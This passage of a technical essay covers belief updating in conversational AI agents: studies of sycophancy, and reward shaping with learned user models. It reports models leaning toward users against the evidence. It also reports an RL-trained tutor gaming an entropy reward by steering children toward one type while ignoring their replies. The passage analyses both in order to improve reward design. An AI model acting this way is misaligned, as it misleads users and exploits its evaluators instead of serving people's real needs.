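The agent grows more confident in the wrong type even though the child keeps providing evidence against it. An exact updater would have switched lessons after the first reply. The deluded agent would also have switched then if each reply had favoured "hands-on" by 9 to 1, because its belief in the wrong type would have fallen to 0.33.

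Ortega and colleagues demonstrate a similar runaway with five slot machines, one of which pays 75% of the time and the others 25%. An expert picks the best machine 60% of the time and each of the others 10%. An imitator that counts its own choices as evidence multiplies the odds that a machine is the best one, relative to any other, by 6 each time it picks that machine. A failure to pay only divides those odds by 3, so the odds double even when the machine doesn't pay. In one run of 20 rounds, the imitator chose the same bad machine 19 times, although it paid only five times. Two of its three runs settled on a bad machine. When the imitator treated its choices as interventions, all three runs ended mostly on the best one. Six runs are only an illustration, but their results match what the formulas predict.

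### Conversation compared with passive reading

Samanta and colleagues compared models that take part in a conversation with models that only read the facts. Their first test used 100 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. They split each post into short pieces, usually about eight. In the passive version, the model received these one at a time, with "Noted." as its reply to each. In the active version, a second copy of the model played the poster and retold each piece in a chat, and the model under test replied as an adviser. After each piece, the researchers measured the probability the model gave to the poster being in the wrong.

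Models that took part in the conversation blamed the poster less. This lean towards the user was strongest early on, when most of the evidence was background. Larger models reduced it as more informative facts arrived, while smaller models tended to keep it. By the end, conversation had increased the error when the poster was at fault and reduced it when the poster was not, so the average error changed little for most models. Only 14 of the 100 posters were at fault, so the result for those cases is less certain.

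One conversation resembles the tutor's problem. A poster apologised for texting someone late at night, and Llama 3B replied that the poster had done nothing wrong. Its probability that the poster was at fault fell from 0.46 at the start to 0.25 at the end. In another conversation, the replies were informative. A brewery employee admitted taking damaged cans home against the rules. Llama 70B initially sided with the employee but became certain the employee was at fault as the admissions accumulated. Llama 8B ended with a probability of only 0.06 that the employee was at fault.

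In the second test, on medical triage, the model had to judge how urgently a patient needed care, on a four-level scale, from symptoms the patient described accurately. For five of the seven models, conversation lowered the final probability of the correct level by 5 to 17 percentage points. For the two largest, Qwen 32B and Llama 70B, the difference was within the noise.

### Earlier guesses left in the transcript

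In the film-rating test, Samanta and colleagues put the model's own beliefs into the conversation more directly. After each rating, they asked the model for the user's type and inserted its most probable answer, such as "Profile 3", as the assistant's next message. They call this format self-anchored. An exact updater would ignore these messages because they add no information to the ratings.

All the main results of the film test come from this format. The larger models' beliefs still improved as ratings accumulated, so their early guesses did not prevent them from updating. Samanta and colleagues report no version of the film test with neutral replies, so we can't tell how much of the remaining error comes from the guesses. In the coin test, larger models still overshot even though the assistant said only "Noted.", so calibration can be poor even when a model isn't mistaking its own guesses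 for evidence.

### Eagerness to please and changed wording

The lean towards the poster could come from eagerness to please, which instruction tuning can encourage. A language model graded the advisers' replies on the at-fault cases. When the poster was defensive, it judged 72% of the supportive behaviours unwarranted by the facts so far, even though the system prompt had explicitly told the adviser not to just agree.

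If the models simply adopted the poster's view, their verdicts should follow that view, but they did so only inconsistently. On the at-fault cases, Llama 70B ended at 0.51 when the poster accepted blame and 0.41 when the poster was defensive, as expected. Qwen 3B showed the opposite pattern, with 0.20 and 0.29 respectively. Eagerness to please is also a less natural explanation for triage, because a patient who describes symptoms accurately isn't pressing for a particular answer. But it could work together with self-delusion if a model reassured the user to please them, then treated its own reassurance as evidence.

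The experiments cannot rule out changed wording as a simpler explanation. The simulated user rewrote every fact as a casual message and reacted to what the adviser had said, so the two versions did not contain quite the same evidence. Facts also arrived a turn or two early or late 3% of the time with Qwen models and 15% of the time with Llama models. In the social test, the system prompt also changed from an instruction to judge the case to an instruction to have a conversation.

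The effect of model size is also hard to explain with the self-delusion account. Models that are better at predicting what informed people write should make this error at least as reliably as models that are worse at it, yet the triage gap disappeared in the two largest models. This looks more like smaller models having trouble with long conversations, unless the larger models also committed to less in their replies.

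### Tests that keep the outside evidence fixed

In *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism*, Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025) asked models to choose between two latitudes for a city, then asked again with advice from a fictitious second model. The comparison changed only whether the transcript showed the model's first answer or replaced it with "xx". Gemma 3 12B changed its answer 32.5% of the time when the first answer was hidden and 13.1% of the time when it was visible. When the first answer was visible and the advice contained no information, the model never changed its answer.

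The first answer was a random draw from the model's own probabilities, so seeing it again should not have made any difference. The difference it made fits self-delusion well, but it also fits a learned habit of staying consistent, which is closer to how Kumaran and colleagues interpret it. They also found that models gave too much weight to advice that contradicted them, so a child who openly disagrees with the tutor might move the tutor's belief too far the other way.

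In *What If LLMs Ate Their Words*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) replayed finished conversations in which users had revealed a task bit by bit. They kept the users' messages and replaced the assistant's earlier replies with "Acknowledged." Across 2,973 conversations with five models, including GPT-5.6 Luna and Grok 4.5, scores rose by an average of only 0.027 on a scale from 0 to 1. On a smaller set chosen to test the effect of length, scores rose by 0.069 with the short replacement and by 0.068 with one as long as the original reply, so the shorter transcript did not cause the gain.

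The effect was concentrated in particular replies. Of 237 conversations that had gone badly, 64% had at least one reply whose replacement improved the conversation, though most replacements changed nothing. Trying several replacements in failed conversations will produce some improvements by luck, so Li and colleagues also reran some Qwen3-14B conversations without edits. The edited versions still did better. The tasks were in areas such as code, mathematics and databases, so the study shows that a model's earlier replies can mislead it, but not that they distort its belief about a user.

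### An experiment that would separate the explanations

The simulated children proposed earlier would allow a direct test. The child's words should be identical in every version of a conversation, and the exact likelihood ratio of each reply should not depend on which lesson the tutor offered. Only the tutor's opening message and the explanation of its origin would change:

- The tutor gives a neutral acknowledgement.
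- The tutor offers a story, and the prompt explains that a coin toss chose it.
- The tutor offers a building project, also chosen by a coin toss.
- A previous tutor who knew the child offers a story, and the prompt gives the rates of 90% and 20%.

Before the child replies, the exact belief in "story" is 0.50 in the first three versions and 0.82 in the last. A model that treats its own messages as evidence would move towards 0.82 after the coin selects a story and towards 0.11 after it selects a project. A model biased towards pleasing the child would lean towards whatever the child later said it liked, regardless of the coin. The child's wording could not explain a difference between versions, because it is the same in all of them. The version with the previous tutor would identify a model that gets the other three right only because it ignores every tutor.

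The experimenters could also train two small belief functions on the same simulated children, one with tutors who saw each child's type and one with tutors who did not. If the argument is right, the same opening offer of a story should produce a belief of 0.82 in the first and 0.50 in the second. This would test whether the source of the data matters as much as the formula implies.

### Remedies

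The most direct remedy is to train the belief function on conversations in which the agent chose its messages without seeing the user's type. With simulated users, the designers know each type and can add it as a label afterwards. Training a policy to imitate an expert is harder. Ortega and colleagues propose counterfactual teaching, in which the agent acts on its own guess and an expert who knows the user's type then gives the right action. The agent learns from the expert's answer, but only the agent's own action stays in the transcript. This method needs an expert available during training, because a recording no longer applies once the agent departs from what the expert did. Another recording that starts with the agent's action may involve a different type of user.

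If the only available lessons are by informed tutors, the designers can divide each type's probability by the chance that those tutors would have sent the same messages to that type. Dividing the odds of 4.5:1 by 4.5 returns the tutor's belief to 0.50. For free text, someone has to estimate those chances, which is as hard as estimating the likelihoods of the child's replies. Code that updates the belief outside the language model doesn't need this correction, because it multiplies only the likelihoods of the child's replies. However, the agent's words can still influence the model that estimates those likelihoods.

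Designers could also remove the agent's replies from the belief function's input. *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?* (Huang, Choshen and colleagues, 2026) found that replacing earlier assistant messages with one-sentence summaries often preserved the quality of later responses. The input would still need to include the tutor's questions, because a child's "yes" can't be interpreted without them. A summary such as "the tutor asked whether to tell a story" would keep the question but omit the tutor's mention of a superhero in the bloodstream.

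Finally, a model can learn from the results of its own actions. In *Limitations of Agents Simulated by Predictive Models*, Douglas, Karwowski and colleagues (2024) trained a small model on games in which experts opened padlocks with codes that were partly hidden from the model. The model learned to predict that its own guesses would work. Retraining it on games it had played itself, with the failures labelled, reduced a measure of this delusion from 1.39 to 0.18, but its success rate stayed at about 17%. Douglas and colleagues suggest that training chat models on their own outputs has a similar effect. If so, that training did not stop Gemma 3 from sticking to its own answers when they were visible to it.

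## What happens when a learned belief is used as a training reward

The imitator that kept choosing a bad slot machine misled itself by accident, since nothing rewarded it for being confident. Some training methods reward an agent based on a belief function's estimate of the user. Training then favours messages that move the belief, and a message that exploits an error in the belief function can receive as much reward as one that draws out real evidence.

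### A bonus for learning about the user

Wan and colleagues, whose simulated classroom the tutor is based on, developed a method of this kind called CURIO. Ordinary reinforcement learning gives the tutor a single reward when the conversation ends, so it is hard to tell which early messages helped. The tutor can also do well on average by serving the most common kind of child and ignoring the rest. CURIO adds a bonus after every turn for improving the belief about the child's type.

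The method uses four language models. Training changes the policy model, which writes the tutor's messages. A second, fixed model plays the child, a third scores the finished conversation, and the fourth is the user model. In the classroom experiments, the user model is a frozen Gemma 7B prompted to classify the child. It takes the place of the Bayesian update.

The designers assign each simulated child a type, u*, so they can check the belief against it. CURIO's bonuses come from three ways of scoring a belief. A differential reward is the change in the score over one turn, and a plain reward is the score itself, sometimes plus a constant to set the zero point.

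| | Score | Differential reward | Plain reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | b(u*) | bₜ₊₁(u*) − bₜ(u*) | bₜ₊₁(u*) |
| Log accuracy | log b(u*) | log bₜ₊₁(u*) − log bₜ(u*) | log bₜ₊₁(u*) |
| Entropy | −H(b) | H(bₜ) − H(bₜ₊₁) | −H(bₜ₊₁) |

When a story learner's two replies raise the belief in "story" from 0.50 to 0.75 and then to 0.94, the differential accuracy bonuses are 0.25 and 0.19, and the entropy bonuses are 0.19 and 0.47 bits. If a hands-on learner gave the same two replies, the accuracy bonuses would be −0.25 and −0.19, but the entropy bonuses would stay the same. Entropy measures only how certain the classifier is, so a tutor can earn the full entropy bonus even when the classifier becomes confident in the wrong type.

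### Bonuses that leave the best policy unchanged

Adding a bonus to a reward normally changes which behaviour is best. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, found a kind of bonus that does not. Choose any function Φ that gives each situation a number, called its potential, and add

F(sₜ, sₜ₊₁) = γ · Φ(sₜ₊₁) − Φ(sₜ)

to the reward at each step. Here γ is the discount factor, the fraction of its weight that a reward keeps with each step of delay. Over T steps, the discounted bonuses add up to

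γᵀ · Φ(s_T) − Φ(s₀),

because every potential in between appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign. If the process never ends, γ is below 1 and Φ is bounded, the first term shrinks to zero. The total bonus is then −Φ(s₀), which is the same for every policy and so can't change which one is best. Ng and colleagues also proved that no other bonus for moving between situations has this guarantee unless one assumes more about the problem.

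Their theorem covers problems with nothing hidden. *Potential-Based Intrinsic Motivation* (2024) credits Eck, Soh, Devlin and Kudenko with extending it to partially observable problems. The extension holds for the tutor because the potentials cancel within each conversation, whether or not the tutor can observe the type that the accuracy score depends on.

The theorem holds for almost any potential Φ, so the best policy would stay the same even if Φ came from a very inaccurate classifier. If the theorem applied to real lessons, designers could safely train against any belief function, and a bad one would only slow learning. Wan and colleagues use the theorem to justify the differential rewards, which they suggest only make a good policy easier to find.

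### The bonus that remains when the lesson ends

Lessons end, however, so the final potential stays in the total. Without discounting, the bonuses add up to the final potential minus the first. For example, the story learner's two accuracy bonuses sum to 0.44, which is 0.94 minus 0.50. Discounting shrinks the final potential slowly. With γ at 0.95, 60% of it is left after ten turns. *On the Sample Efficiency of Abstractions and Potential-Based Reward Shaping* (2024) points out that the final situation depends on the policy, so maximizing the shaped reward over a finite horizon is not the same as maximizing the original one.

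Rewarding the tutor for accurate beliefs can change its best policy even when its beliefs are exact. At a belief of 0.75, asking a second question doesn't help the tutor choose a lesson, but it raises the expected accuracy of the final belief by about 0.047. If the reward is 10 points per unit of accuracy, the tutor gains an expected 0.47 points by asking, so it should ask whenever it would lose fewer points than that to the child's impatience.

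The standard remedy is to set the potential to zero at the end of the conversation. In the example, the tutor would gain 0.25 on the first turn and lose 0.75 on the last, for a total of −0.50. Every conversation that starts from a belief of 0.50 has that total, so the guarantee holds again. *Exploiting Multiple Abstractions in Episodic RL via Reward Shaping* (2023) describes this remedy but does not adopt it. With it, all episodes that fail to reach the goal have the same return. The paper's method learns faster but lacks the guarantee.

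A similar trade-off applies to CURIO. Without the final potential, the bonuses would affect only the timing of the tutor's credit, and the tutor could in principle find the same policy without them. Keeping the final potential makes knowing the child's type at the end a goal in its own right. A gain from CURIO could come from either effect, and repeating the training with a final potential of zero would show how much each contributes.

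Another problem with log accuracy is that log b(u*) falls without limit as the belief in the true type approaches zero. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) assumes a bounded potential in its infinite-horizon version of the theorem. Designers can meet that condition by setting a small minimum, such as 0.001, for the probability in the formula.

Plain rewards have no such guarantee, because their terms don't cancel. Once the classifier gives the true type a probability of 0.94, every further turn adds 0.94, or 0.44 if a probability of 0.50 counts as zero. Starting from 0.50, the differential version can add at most 0.50 over the whole conversation. *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026) warns that repeated bonuses of this kind can favour longer episodes. In Wan and colleagues' classroom, plain rewards led to longer conversations.

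### What the bonuses did in two simulations

In the first of Wan and colleagues' tasks, the agent is a health adviser that questions a simulated user and then recommends an exercise strategy. The right strategy depends on the user's profile, and the agent gets its end-of-conversation reward only for recommending it. The starting model was right 54% of the time. Ordinary multi-turn reinforcement learning raised this to 68.5%, and the best result with CURIO was 87.5%.

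Ordinary training also generalised less well to new users than CURIO did. Wan and colleagues suspect that the ordinarily trained model had memorised links between superficial details and strategies, while CURIO taught the model to ask questions that distinguish user types. This task suits CURIO well because a correct recommendation depends on the user's type, so the leftover bonus for a good final belief reinforces similar behaviour to the main reward.

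The quality of a lesson depends on more than how well it suits the child. To judge the CURIO tutors, Wan and colleagues had Google's Gemini compare the tutors' conversations with those of a tutor trained without the bonus. The table shows how often Gemini preferred the CURIO tutor, so 50% means no difference.

| Bonus | Preferred for personalization | Preferred for quality |
|---|---|---|
| Differential accuracy | 75% | 40% |
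| Differential log accuracy | 74% | 58% |
| Plain accuracy | 63% | 41% |

All three bonuses improved personalization, but only differential log accuracy also improved the conversations overall. Wan and colleagues say that the potential-based rewards harmed quality less than the others. The two accuracy rewards don't fit this pattern, since the differential version scored 40% and the plain one 41%. Avoiding repeated bonuses therefore can't fully explain the good result with log accuracy.

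The personalization scores may overstate CURIO's advantage, because the comparison tutor had also learned a shortcut. It used a "role-playing video" style for every child, which blends the two ways of learning without being either. Its reward model, which did not take the child's type into account, still scored that style highly. Part of CURIO's lead may come from avoiding this shortcut.

### Why a tutor pushed children towards one type

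The entropy rewards failed in a more worrying way. Tutors trained with them did very well with one type of child and badly with the other. In one case, the tutor insisted on hands-on lessons even though the student had expressed a preference for storytelling. Wan and colleagues call this "controlling behavior" and think the policy was pushing the classifier to label the student as one particular type.

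An exact updater would have given the tutor nothing to gain by this. For any message a, the average of the next belief over the possible replies r is

Σ P(r | a) · [b(u) · T(r | a, u) / P(r | a)] = b(u) · Σ T(r | a, u) = b(u),

where P(r | a) is the overall probability of the reply. This is the martingale property again, and it holds whichever message the tutor sends, so no message has an expected push towards "hands-on".

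The result is stronger for an individual child. If the likelihoods are correct and the child is a story learner, the expected belief in "story" can't fall after any message. After the tutor's first question, for example, it rises from 0.50 to 0.58 on average. So the entropy reward would be harmless in this respect under exact updating, because the tutor could lower the expected entropy only by getting informative replies.

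A learned belief function has no such guarantee. It can fail, for example, by counting the tutor's own offers as evidence, as a function trained on well-informed human tutors would. In the earlier example, offering a story raised that function's belief in "story" from 0.50 to 0.82, and offering a building project lowered it to 0.11.

Suppose that half the children are story learners, that they answer any offer with an "OK" that carries no evidence, and that the function handles answers to the tutor's question correctly. The table gives the average differential bonus for three opening messages, with entropy and log accuracy in bits.

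| Opening message | Entropy | Accuracy | Log accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ask how the child likes to learn | 0.12 | 0.08 | 0.12 |
| Offer a story | 0.32 | 0 | −0.37 |
| Offer a building project | 0.50 | 0 | −0.67 |

A tutor trained on the entropy reward would open every lesson with a building project, since that brings four times the reward of asking the question. It would also tend to keep offering projects when the child's replies favoured stories. After two project offers, the function's odds on "hands-on" would be 64:1. If the child then gave a reply that favoured "story" by 5 to 1, the odds would fall to about 13:1. Offering a third project would raise them to 102:1, while switching to a story would cut them to less than 3:1, so the tutor would get more reward by ignoring the child's reply.

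Gemma 7B may have had a different weakness, but any reliable way to change its belief without evidence would create the same incentive. Because Gemma's weights were frozen, a trick that worked once would keep working throughout training.

### What the true type adds, and where it comes from

With an accuracy reward, a tutor that pushes every child towards "hands-on" gains as much from the hands-on learners as it loses on the story learners, at least when the two are equally common. To do better, it has to find out which type of learner each child is. Wan and colleagues report that accuracy-based rewards generally resolved the controlling behaviour. The simulation also fixes each child's true type, so the tutor gets no reward for talking a child into a preference that is easier to serve.

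Rewarding accuracy, meaning the probability the classifier assigns to the child's true type, can still favor exaggerated beliefs. Suppose the classifier correctly puts "hands-on" at 0.75 and the tutor offers a project, which raises the classifier's belief to 0.96 without any new evidence. Because the child is a hands-on learner three times in four, average accuracy rises by about 0.1. Average log accuracy falls by 0.39 bits because the log penalizes confident errors heavily. Log accuracy is the better reward when the classifier can be fooled because, unlike plain probability, it is a proper scoring rule.

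Log accuracy also gives a smaller reward for strengthening a belief that is already nearly certain. Raising the belief in the true type from 0.94 to 0.99 earns 0.07 bits, while raising it from 0.10 to 0.15 earns 0.58. The accuracy bonus is 0.05 in both cases, so a tutor trained on accuracy might keep coaxing the child to restate a preference that is already clear. That would fit the quality scores of 40% and 58%, though the scores alone can't show it.

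This method requires knowing the true type during training. Simulated children come with labels, and the trained tutor needs none for real children because the bonus is computed only during training. But the tutor has learned to question simulated children, who may reveal their type more readily than real ones do. Training on real lessons would require someone to establish how each child learns best, perhaps by trying several methods and testing the results, and few chatbot users would go through that.

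To detect a general push toward one type, designers need only the share of each type in the group, which a survey could estimate. If the types are equally common and the belief function is exact, the final belief in "hands-on" should average 0.50 over many children, whatever the tutor says to them. An average of 0.80 would mean that something besides the children's evidence is moving the belief. Comparing the tutor before and after training would show whether the training caused it. This check would miss errors that cancel out, such as pushing half the story learners one way and half the hands-on learners the other.

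### An entropy reward that improved recommendations

In *Ask to Be Sure*, Bai, Liao and colleagues (2026) trained a film recommender with an entropy reward and found that the recommender made better recommendations in fewer turns. Their reward needs no list of user types. They give the model the conversation so far, ask it five times for the user's top five films, and count how often each film appears, giving more weight to films near the top of a list. The entropy of the resulting distribution measures how uncertain the model is about what to recommend.

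One version of the reward is the drop in entropy from just before the assistant's message to just after the user's reply. The other is the drop from the same starting point to the end of the conversation. Measuring entropy can distinguish replies that a language-model judge scores almost the same. For one request for a comedy, a judge scored two possible replies 0.9 and 0.8 for interactivity, but entropy fell by 1.73 bits after one and 0.73 bits after the other.

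Those are large differences for this measure. The entropy is about 2.2 bits when all five lists are identical and 4.6 when they have no films in common. Across 300 conversations between people, the entropy fell by an average of only 0.04 bits per turn.

For training, Claude Sonnet 4 played users based on real conversations, and Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, a very small model, wrote two candidate replies at each turn. Direct preference optimization (DPO) then trained the model to favor the reply with the higher reward. Bai and colleagues compared their reward with that of an earlier method, CollabLLM, whose reward combines a language model's rating of interactivity with a check on whether the assistant recommended the film the real user had accepted. The table shows, for two collections of conversations, how often the trained recommenders found a correct film in simulated conversations and how many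 turns that took.

| Reward used in DPO | INSPIRED: found | INSPIRED: turns | ReDial: found | ReDial: turns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 21.5% | 3.37 | 25.4% | 2.94 |
| CollabLLM | 26.6% | 3.12 | 30.0% | 2.86 |
| Entropy, one turn | 27.9% | 3.07 | 31.6% | 2.75 |
| Entropy, whole conversation | 27.0% | 3.05 | 32.8% | 2.74 |

On INSPIRED, the best entropy reward scores 1.3 points higher than CollabLLM's reward, a difference of about one conversation out of the 99 in the test set. The 2.8-point lead on ReDial is more convincing because that test set had 1,036 conversations.

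Bai and colleagues present the reward as a way to train without knowing the right film, but their experiment did not fully test this. They generated the training conversations with the CollabLLM reward, which depends partly on the accepted film, and at every turn continued from the reply that reward favoured. They used entropy only afterwards, to decide which reply in each pair was better. The right answers had therefore already influenced the conversations to which they applied the entropy reward.

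In principle, this reward has the same weakness as the entropy-trained tutor's. After recommending a thriller, an assistant may list more thrillers whatever the user replies, which would lower its entropy without it learning anything. The recommender's training was much less able to reinforce this weakness because it used a fixed set of replies written by the original model. CURIO's policy kept holding new conversations as it changed, so training could reinforce any behavior that exploited the reward and make it more and more frequent.

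*InfoPO* also rewards gaining information, but it credits turns whose feedback measurably changes the agent's next actions. A misleading answer from the user changes those actions too, so the reward doesn't show that the agent learned something true. Answers that pushed the agent back and forth could also earn credit each time, whereas the entropy changes in CURIO's differential reward would cancel.

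Bai and colleagues plan to try their reward with training methods that generate new conversations as the model learns, which would create conditions much closer to those in which the entropy-trained tutor failed. They could watch for the same failure by measuring entropy and the share of correct films throughout training. If entropy kept falling after the share of correct films stopped rising, the recommender would be becoming more certain without getting better at finding what users want.

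## Whether exact updating is the right target for real users

A tutor that updates exactly can still grow more certain without learning anything true, because its prior and likelihoods describe a simplified model of the child. Real users may fit none of the listed types, act against their own stated preferences, or change during the conversation.

### A child who fits neither type

If a child learns best by arguing, and so fits neither of the tutor's types, "story" and "hands-on", each reply can make the tutor's estimate more confident and still wrong. Suppose each reply has a probability of 0.10 under "story" and 0.05 under "hands-on". Starting from even odds, the tutor assigns "story" a probability of 97% after five independent replies (odds of 32:1) and 99.9% after ten.

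A model is misspecified when none of its options matches the process that produced the data. Jewson (2026), in *Bayesian inference under model misspecification*, points out that this is harder to fix than a bad prior, because the prior's influence fades as data accumulate, while more data generally do not correct a wrong likelihood.

When none of the options is exactly right, the posterior concentrates on the one closest to the truth in Kullback–Leibler divergence as evidence accumulates. For the tutor, this is the type that gives the child's actual replies the highest average log probability. Jewson credits the general result to several works, the earliest being Berk's *Limiting Behavior of Posterior Distributions when the Model is Incorrect* (1966). Kleijn and van der Vaart proved a version for much richer models in *Misspecification in Infinite-Dimensional Bayesian Statistics* (2006).

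Berk also gave an example in which the posterior never settles. Something similar happens to the tutor if each of the child's replies is equally likely to favour "story" or "hands-on", by 2 to 1 in either case. The two types are then equally close to the truth, and the odds wander. After 100 replies, the tutor would still be at least 98% sure of one type or the other in about six conversations out of ten.

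Even when the posterior settles on the least bad type, that type's lesson may not be the best one for the child, because the likelihoods measure how the child talks. A child who argues may sound more like a story learner but still learn more from building a pump.

### Adding "none of these"

The designers could add a third type, "none of these", for every child the list leaves out. They would also have to choose its likelihood, which is hard because the type is defined only by exclusion. Suppose they sort replies into five kinds and assume that an unlisted child gives each kind with probability 0.20. They give this type a prior of 0.10 and the other two 0.45 each. After five argumentative replies, "none of these" has a probability of 0.87 and "story" has 0.12. The third type makes little difference for a real story learner, because the two replies from the original example still raise the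 belief in "story" to 0.91, compared with 0.94 before.

This success depends on how many kinds of reply the designers chose to distinguish. With twenty kinds, "none of these" would give each one a probability of 0.05, and "story" would again be the most probable type. Free text has no obvious number of kinds. The designers could instead use the probability a language model gives the child's words when the prompt names no type. But the model may predict real story learners better this way than when it plays a stereotyped one, and then children who fit a listed type would be assigned to "none of these".

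The tutor also can't tell from the extra type which lesson to give. It would have to ask an open question or propose new types, as BED-LLM and HyperTrace propose candidates.

A simpler check uses the total probability of the reply, which the program already computes when it normalizes the posterior. For the arguing child's first message, this is 0.075. If earlier pupils' replies usually had a probability near 0.4, a run of values below 0.1 would suggest that the list of types is incomplete. This check needs records from other children, but not a likelihood for the missing type.

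### Weakening every update

Another remedy is to treat all evidence as weaker than the likelihoods imply:

bₜ₊₁(u) ∝ T(sₜ₊₁ | sₜ, aₜ, u)^η · bₜ(u),

where η, the learning rate, lies between 0 and 1. Setting η = 1 gives Bayes' rule, and η = 0 leaves the prior unchanged forever. Unlike discounting, a weakened update gives the first and last replies the same reduced weight and keeps the prior at full strength.

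Grünwald and van Ommen (2014), in *Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models*, showed why this can help. They generated data from a flat line, with about half the points scattered around it and the rest exactly on it at a single spot. Their models included the flat line but wrongly assumed the same amount of scatter everywhere. As the data grew, standard Bayesian updating moved towards increasingly complicated curves and predicted badly. The posterior can therefore fail to find even the least bad option, and the theorems that rule this out require stronger conditions when the model is wrong.

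Grünwald and van Ommen's method, SafeBayes, chooses η from the data. In one example with 100 data points, it chose about 0.4 and predicted well. When the model was correct, SafeBayes did almost as well as standard updating. They designed their data to expose the problem, and they say further study is needed to see whether it occurs in real data. They also consider standard updating fine for anyone who only wants a low log loss on the next observation.

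For the tutor, η = 0.4 makes five replies count as two. The table compares the remedies, using the same "none of these" type as before. Each cell gives the belief in "story".

| Method | Arguing child, 5 replies | Arguing child, 20 replies | Story learner, original 2 replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact update, two types | 0.97 | above 0.999 | 0.94 |
| Exact update with "none of these" | 0.12 | below 0.001 | 0.91 |
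| Weakened update, η = 0.4 | 0.80 | 0.996 | 0.75 |

Weakening the updates only delays the wrong conclusion about the arguing child. When the likelihoods are right, a tutor using η = 0.4 needs two and a half times as much evidence to become equally sure that a child really is a story learner. Weakening works better when pieces of evidence overlap. If a child's good mood affects five replies so that together they provide only as much evidence as two independent ones, η = 0.4 is about right.

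A tutor with five replies has too little data to choose η, so the designers would have to set it using earlier pupils. They could pick the value that makes the tutor's beliefs calibrated, so that 80% of the children given a 0.8 probability of being story learners turn out to be story learners. One value may not be enough, because some replies can mislead far more than others. Jewson notes that a single learning rate cannot in general correct the uncertainty about every parameter. Softening all the likelihoods can also make predictions worse, as it generally did in Wang and colleagues' survey program.

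### Five hundred people choosing flights

The flight-booking study provides evidence on how well exact updating works with real people. Qiu and colleagues asked 500 participants to rate their preferences for the four flight features and then choose a flight in each of five rounds. They told participants to follow their stated preferences and required them to think for at least 30 seconds before each choice. Even so, participants' choices matched those preferences only 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% for random choices. Only about 40% of the data came from people who were consistent in at least four rounds.

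Untrained language models did well with these users from the start but did not improve over the rounds. Most participants wanted cheap flights, for example, so a model could do well by guessing what people usually like. To check this explanation, Qiu and colleagues looked only at simulated users whose preferences matched those stated by some participant. Untrained Gemma scored about 60% with them, compared with 37% across all 624 types. Gemma had a good prior but updated it poorly. Its accuracy fell over the rounds when the researchers scored its recommendations against participants' stated preferences instead of their actual choices.

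The models that learned to imitate the exact Bayesian Assistant did better with real people than the assistant did. Qiu and colleagues take this as a sign that language models are more robust to noise than symbolic programs.

A narrower explanation may be that the assistant's likelihood is always 1 or 0, which leaves no room for slips. If someone who wants cheap flights misreads one price, the assistant permanently eliminates that person's true type. A user who slips on 10% of choices has a 41% chance of slipping at least once in five rounds. Several slips could eliminate every type, and Bayes' rule would then require dividing zero by zero.

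A small change to the likelihood avoids this. If the likelihood gives a user's favourite flight probability 0.90 and each of the others 0.05, a slip divides the true type's odds by 18 relative to a type that fits the choice. The next choice that fits only the true type multiplies them by 18. The update is still exact. Jewson describes a traditional version of the same idea for measurements, in which statisticians replace the bell curve with a heavier-tailed distribution so that one outlier matters less.

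The study is therefore evidence against the assistant's likelihood, not against Bayes' rule. Qiu and colleagues also tested simulated users who sometimes chose a wrong flight, and the results support this reading. The assistant was best when users made no errors, but the Bayesian-taught Gemma held up better at error rates between 10% and 60%. If these users covered all the types evenly, as in the main tests, the assistant's prior was correct and only its likelihood was wrong. With real people, the even prior was also wrong, because it treated a preference for expensive flights as being as common as a preference for cheap ones.

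The comparison lacks an exact updater that assumes a realistic mix of preferences and a realistic error rate. Such an updater might still do worse than the trained models, because some of the users' apparent errors may be deliberate choices. For example, a user might refuse any flight before 7 a.m. but otherwise ignore departure time. Four weights cannot express that rule, so a choice that follows it would look like an error. Allowing for random errors would keep the updater from ruling out its best approximation of this user, but it would never learn the rule.

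### Users who change

So far the user's type has been fixed. If it can change, the exact update needs the extra step in Lison's rule, which first carries the old belief forward:

b̃ₜ₊₁(u′) = Σ P(u′ | u, aₜ) · bₜ(u), summed over all types u,

where P(u′ | u, aₜ) is the probability that a user of type u becomes type u′ after the agent's message. The ordinary update then follows, with this forecast as the prior.

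Suppose there is a 10% chance at every turn that the child switches between preferring stories and preferring hands-on work, and that ten replies in a row each favour "story" by 3 to 1. An updater that assumes a fixed type reaches odds of 59,049:1 for "story", while the two-step updater's belief levels off at 0.95. If the replies then start to favour "hands-on" by 3 to 1, the two-step updater's belief shifts to "hands-on" after two replies, and the fixed-type updater's after eleven.

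Old evidence should therefore lose weight faster when users change more often. The discount factors below 1 that researchers fitted to language models are errors only when the rate of forgetting doesn't match the rate of change.

A constant discount is also a crude substitute for the transition step. It pulls the belief towards equal probabilities, even if nearly all children who tire of stories take up building and few go back. It also discounts evidence about every attribute at the same rate. A vegan who moves from finding a restaurant to booking a table has changed tasks but is still vegan, so an updater needs a separate rate of change for each attribute it tracks.

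The coherence tests must also account for users who change over time. The agent's forecast for next week can reasonably differ from its forecast for tomorrow if the child's tastes are likely to drift. The agent can also update its belief about the user after sending a message but before getting a reply, because the message itself may have changed the user. That update is justified only if the agent correctly estimates its own influence.

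### Moving clients towards a decision

*Know You Before You Speak* applies the two steps to counselling. Its agent, PUMA, practises motivational interviewing, in which a counsellor helps people find their own reasons to change a habit. The hidden state is the client's stage of readiness: not considering a change, considering one or preparing for one. Counselling aims to change this state, so modelling it as a fixed type would make no sense.

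PUMA prompts language models to form its belief, make its forecast and choose its next action. It favours actions expected to reduce its uncertainty about the client (weighted 0.4) and bring about a desired response (weighted 0.6). It brought 76% of simulated clients to the preparation stage with Qwen3-8B and 83% with Llama 3.1 8B, compared with 52% and 59% for the best competing counsellor.

Removing the belief component lowered PUMA's success rate on Qwen from 76% to 62%. These percentages fit a test with 29 clients, which would make the difference about four people. On recorded sessions, PUMA identified the client's current stage in 69% of turns, compared with 67% for one long prompt. On a second collection of sessions, PUMA's advantage was larger for forecasting the next stage (53% against 43%) than for identifying the current one (64% against 60%). Explicit modelling seems to help more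 with anticipating a change than with identifying the client's present state.

PUMA's approximate update always gives the forecast a weight of 0.35 when combining it with what the latest message suggests, whereas under Bayes' rule the forecast would count for more after a vague message than after a clear one.

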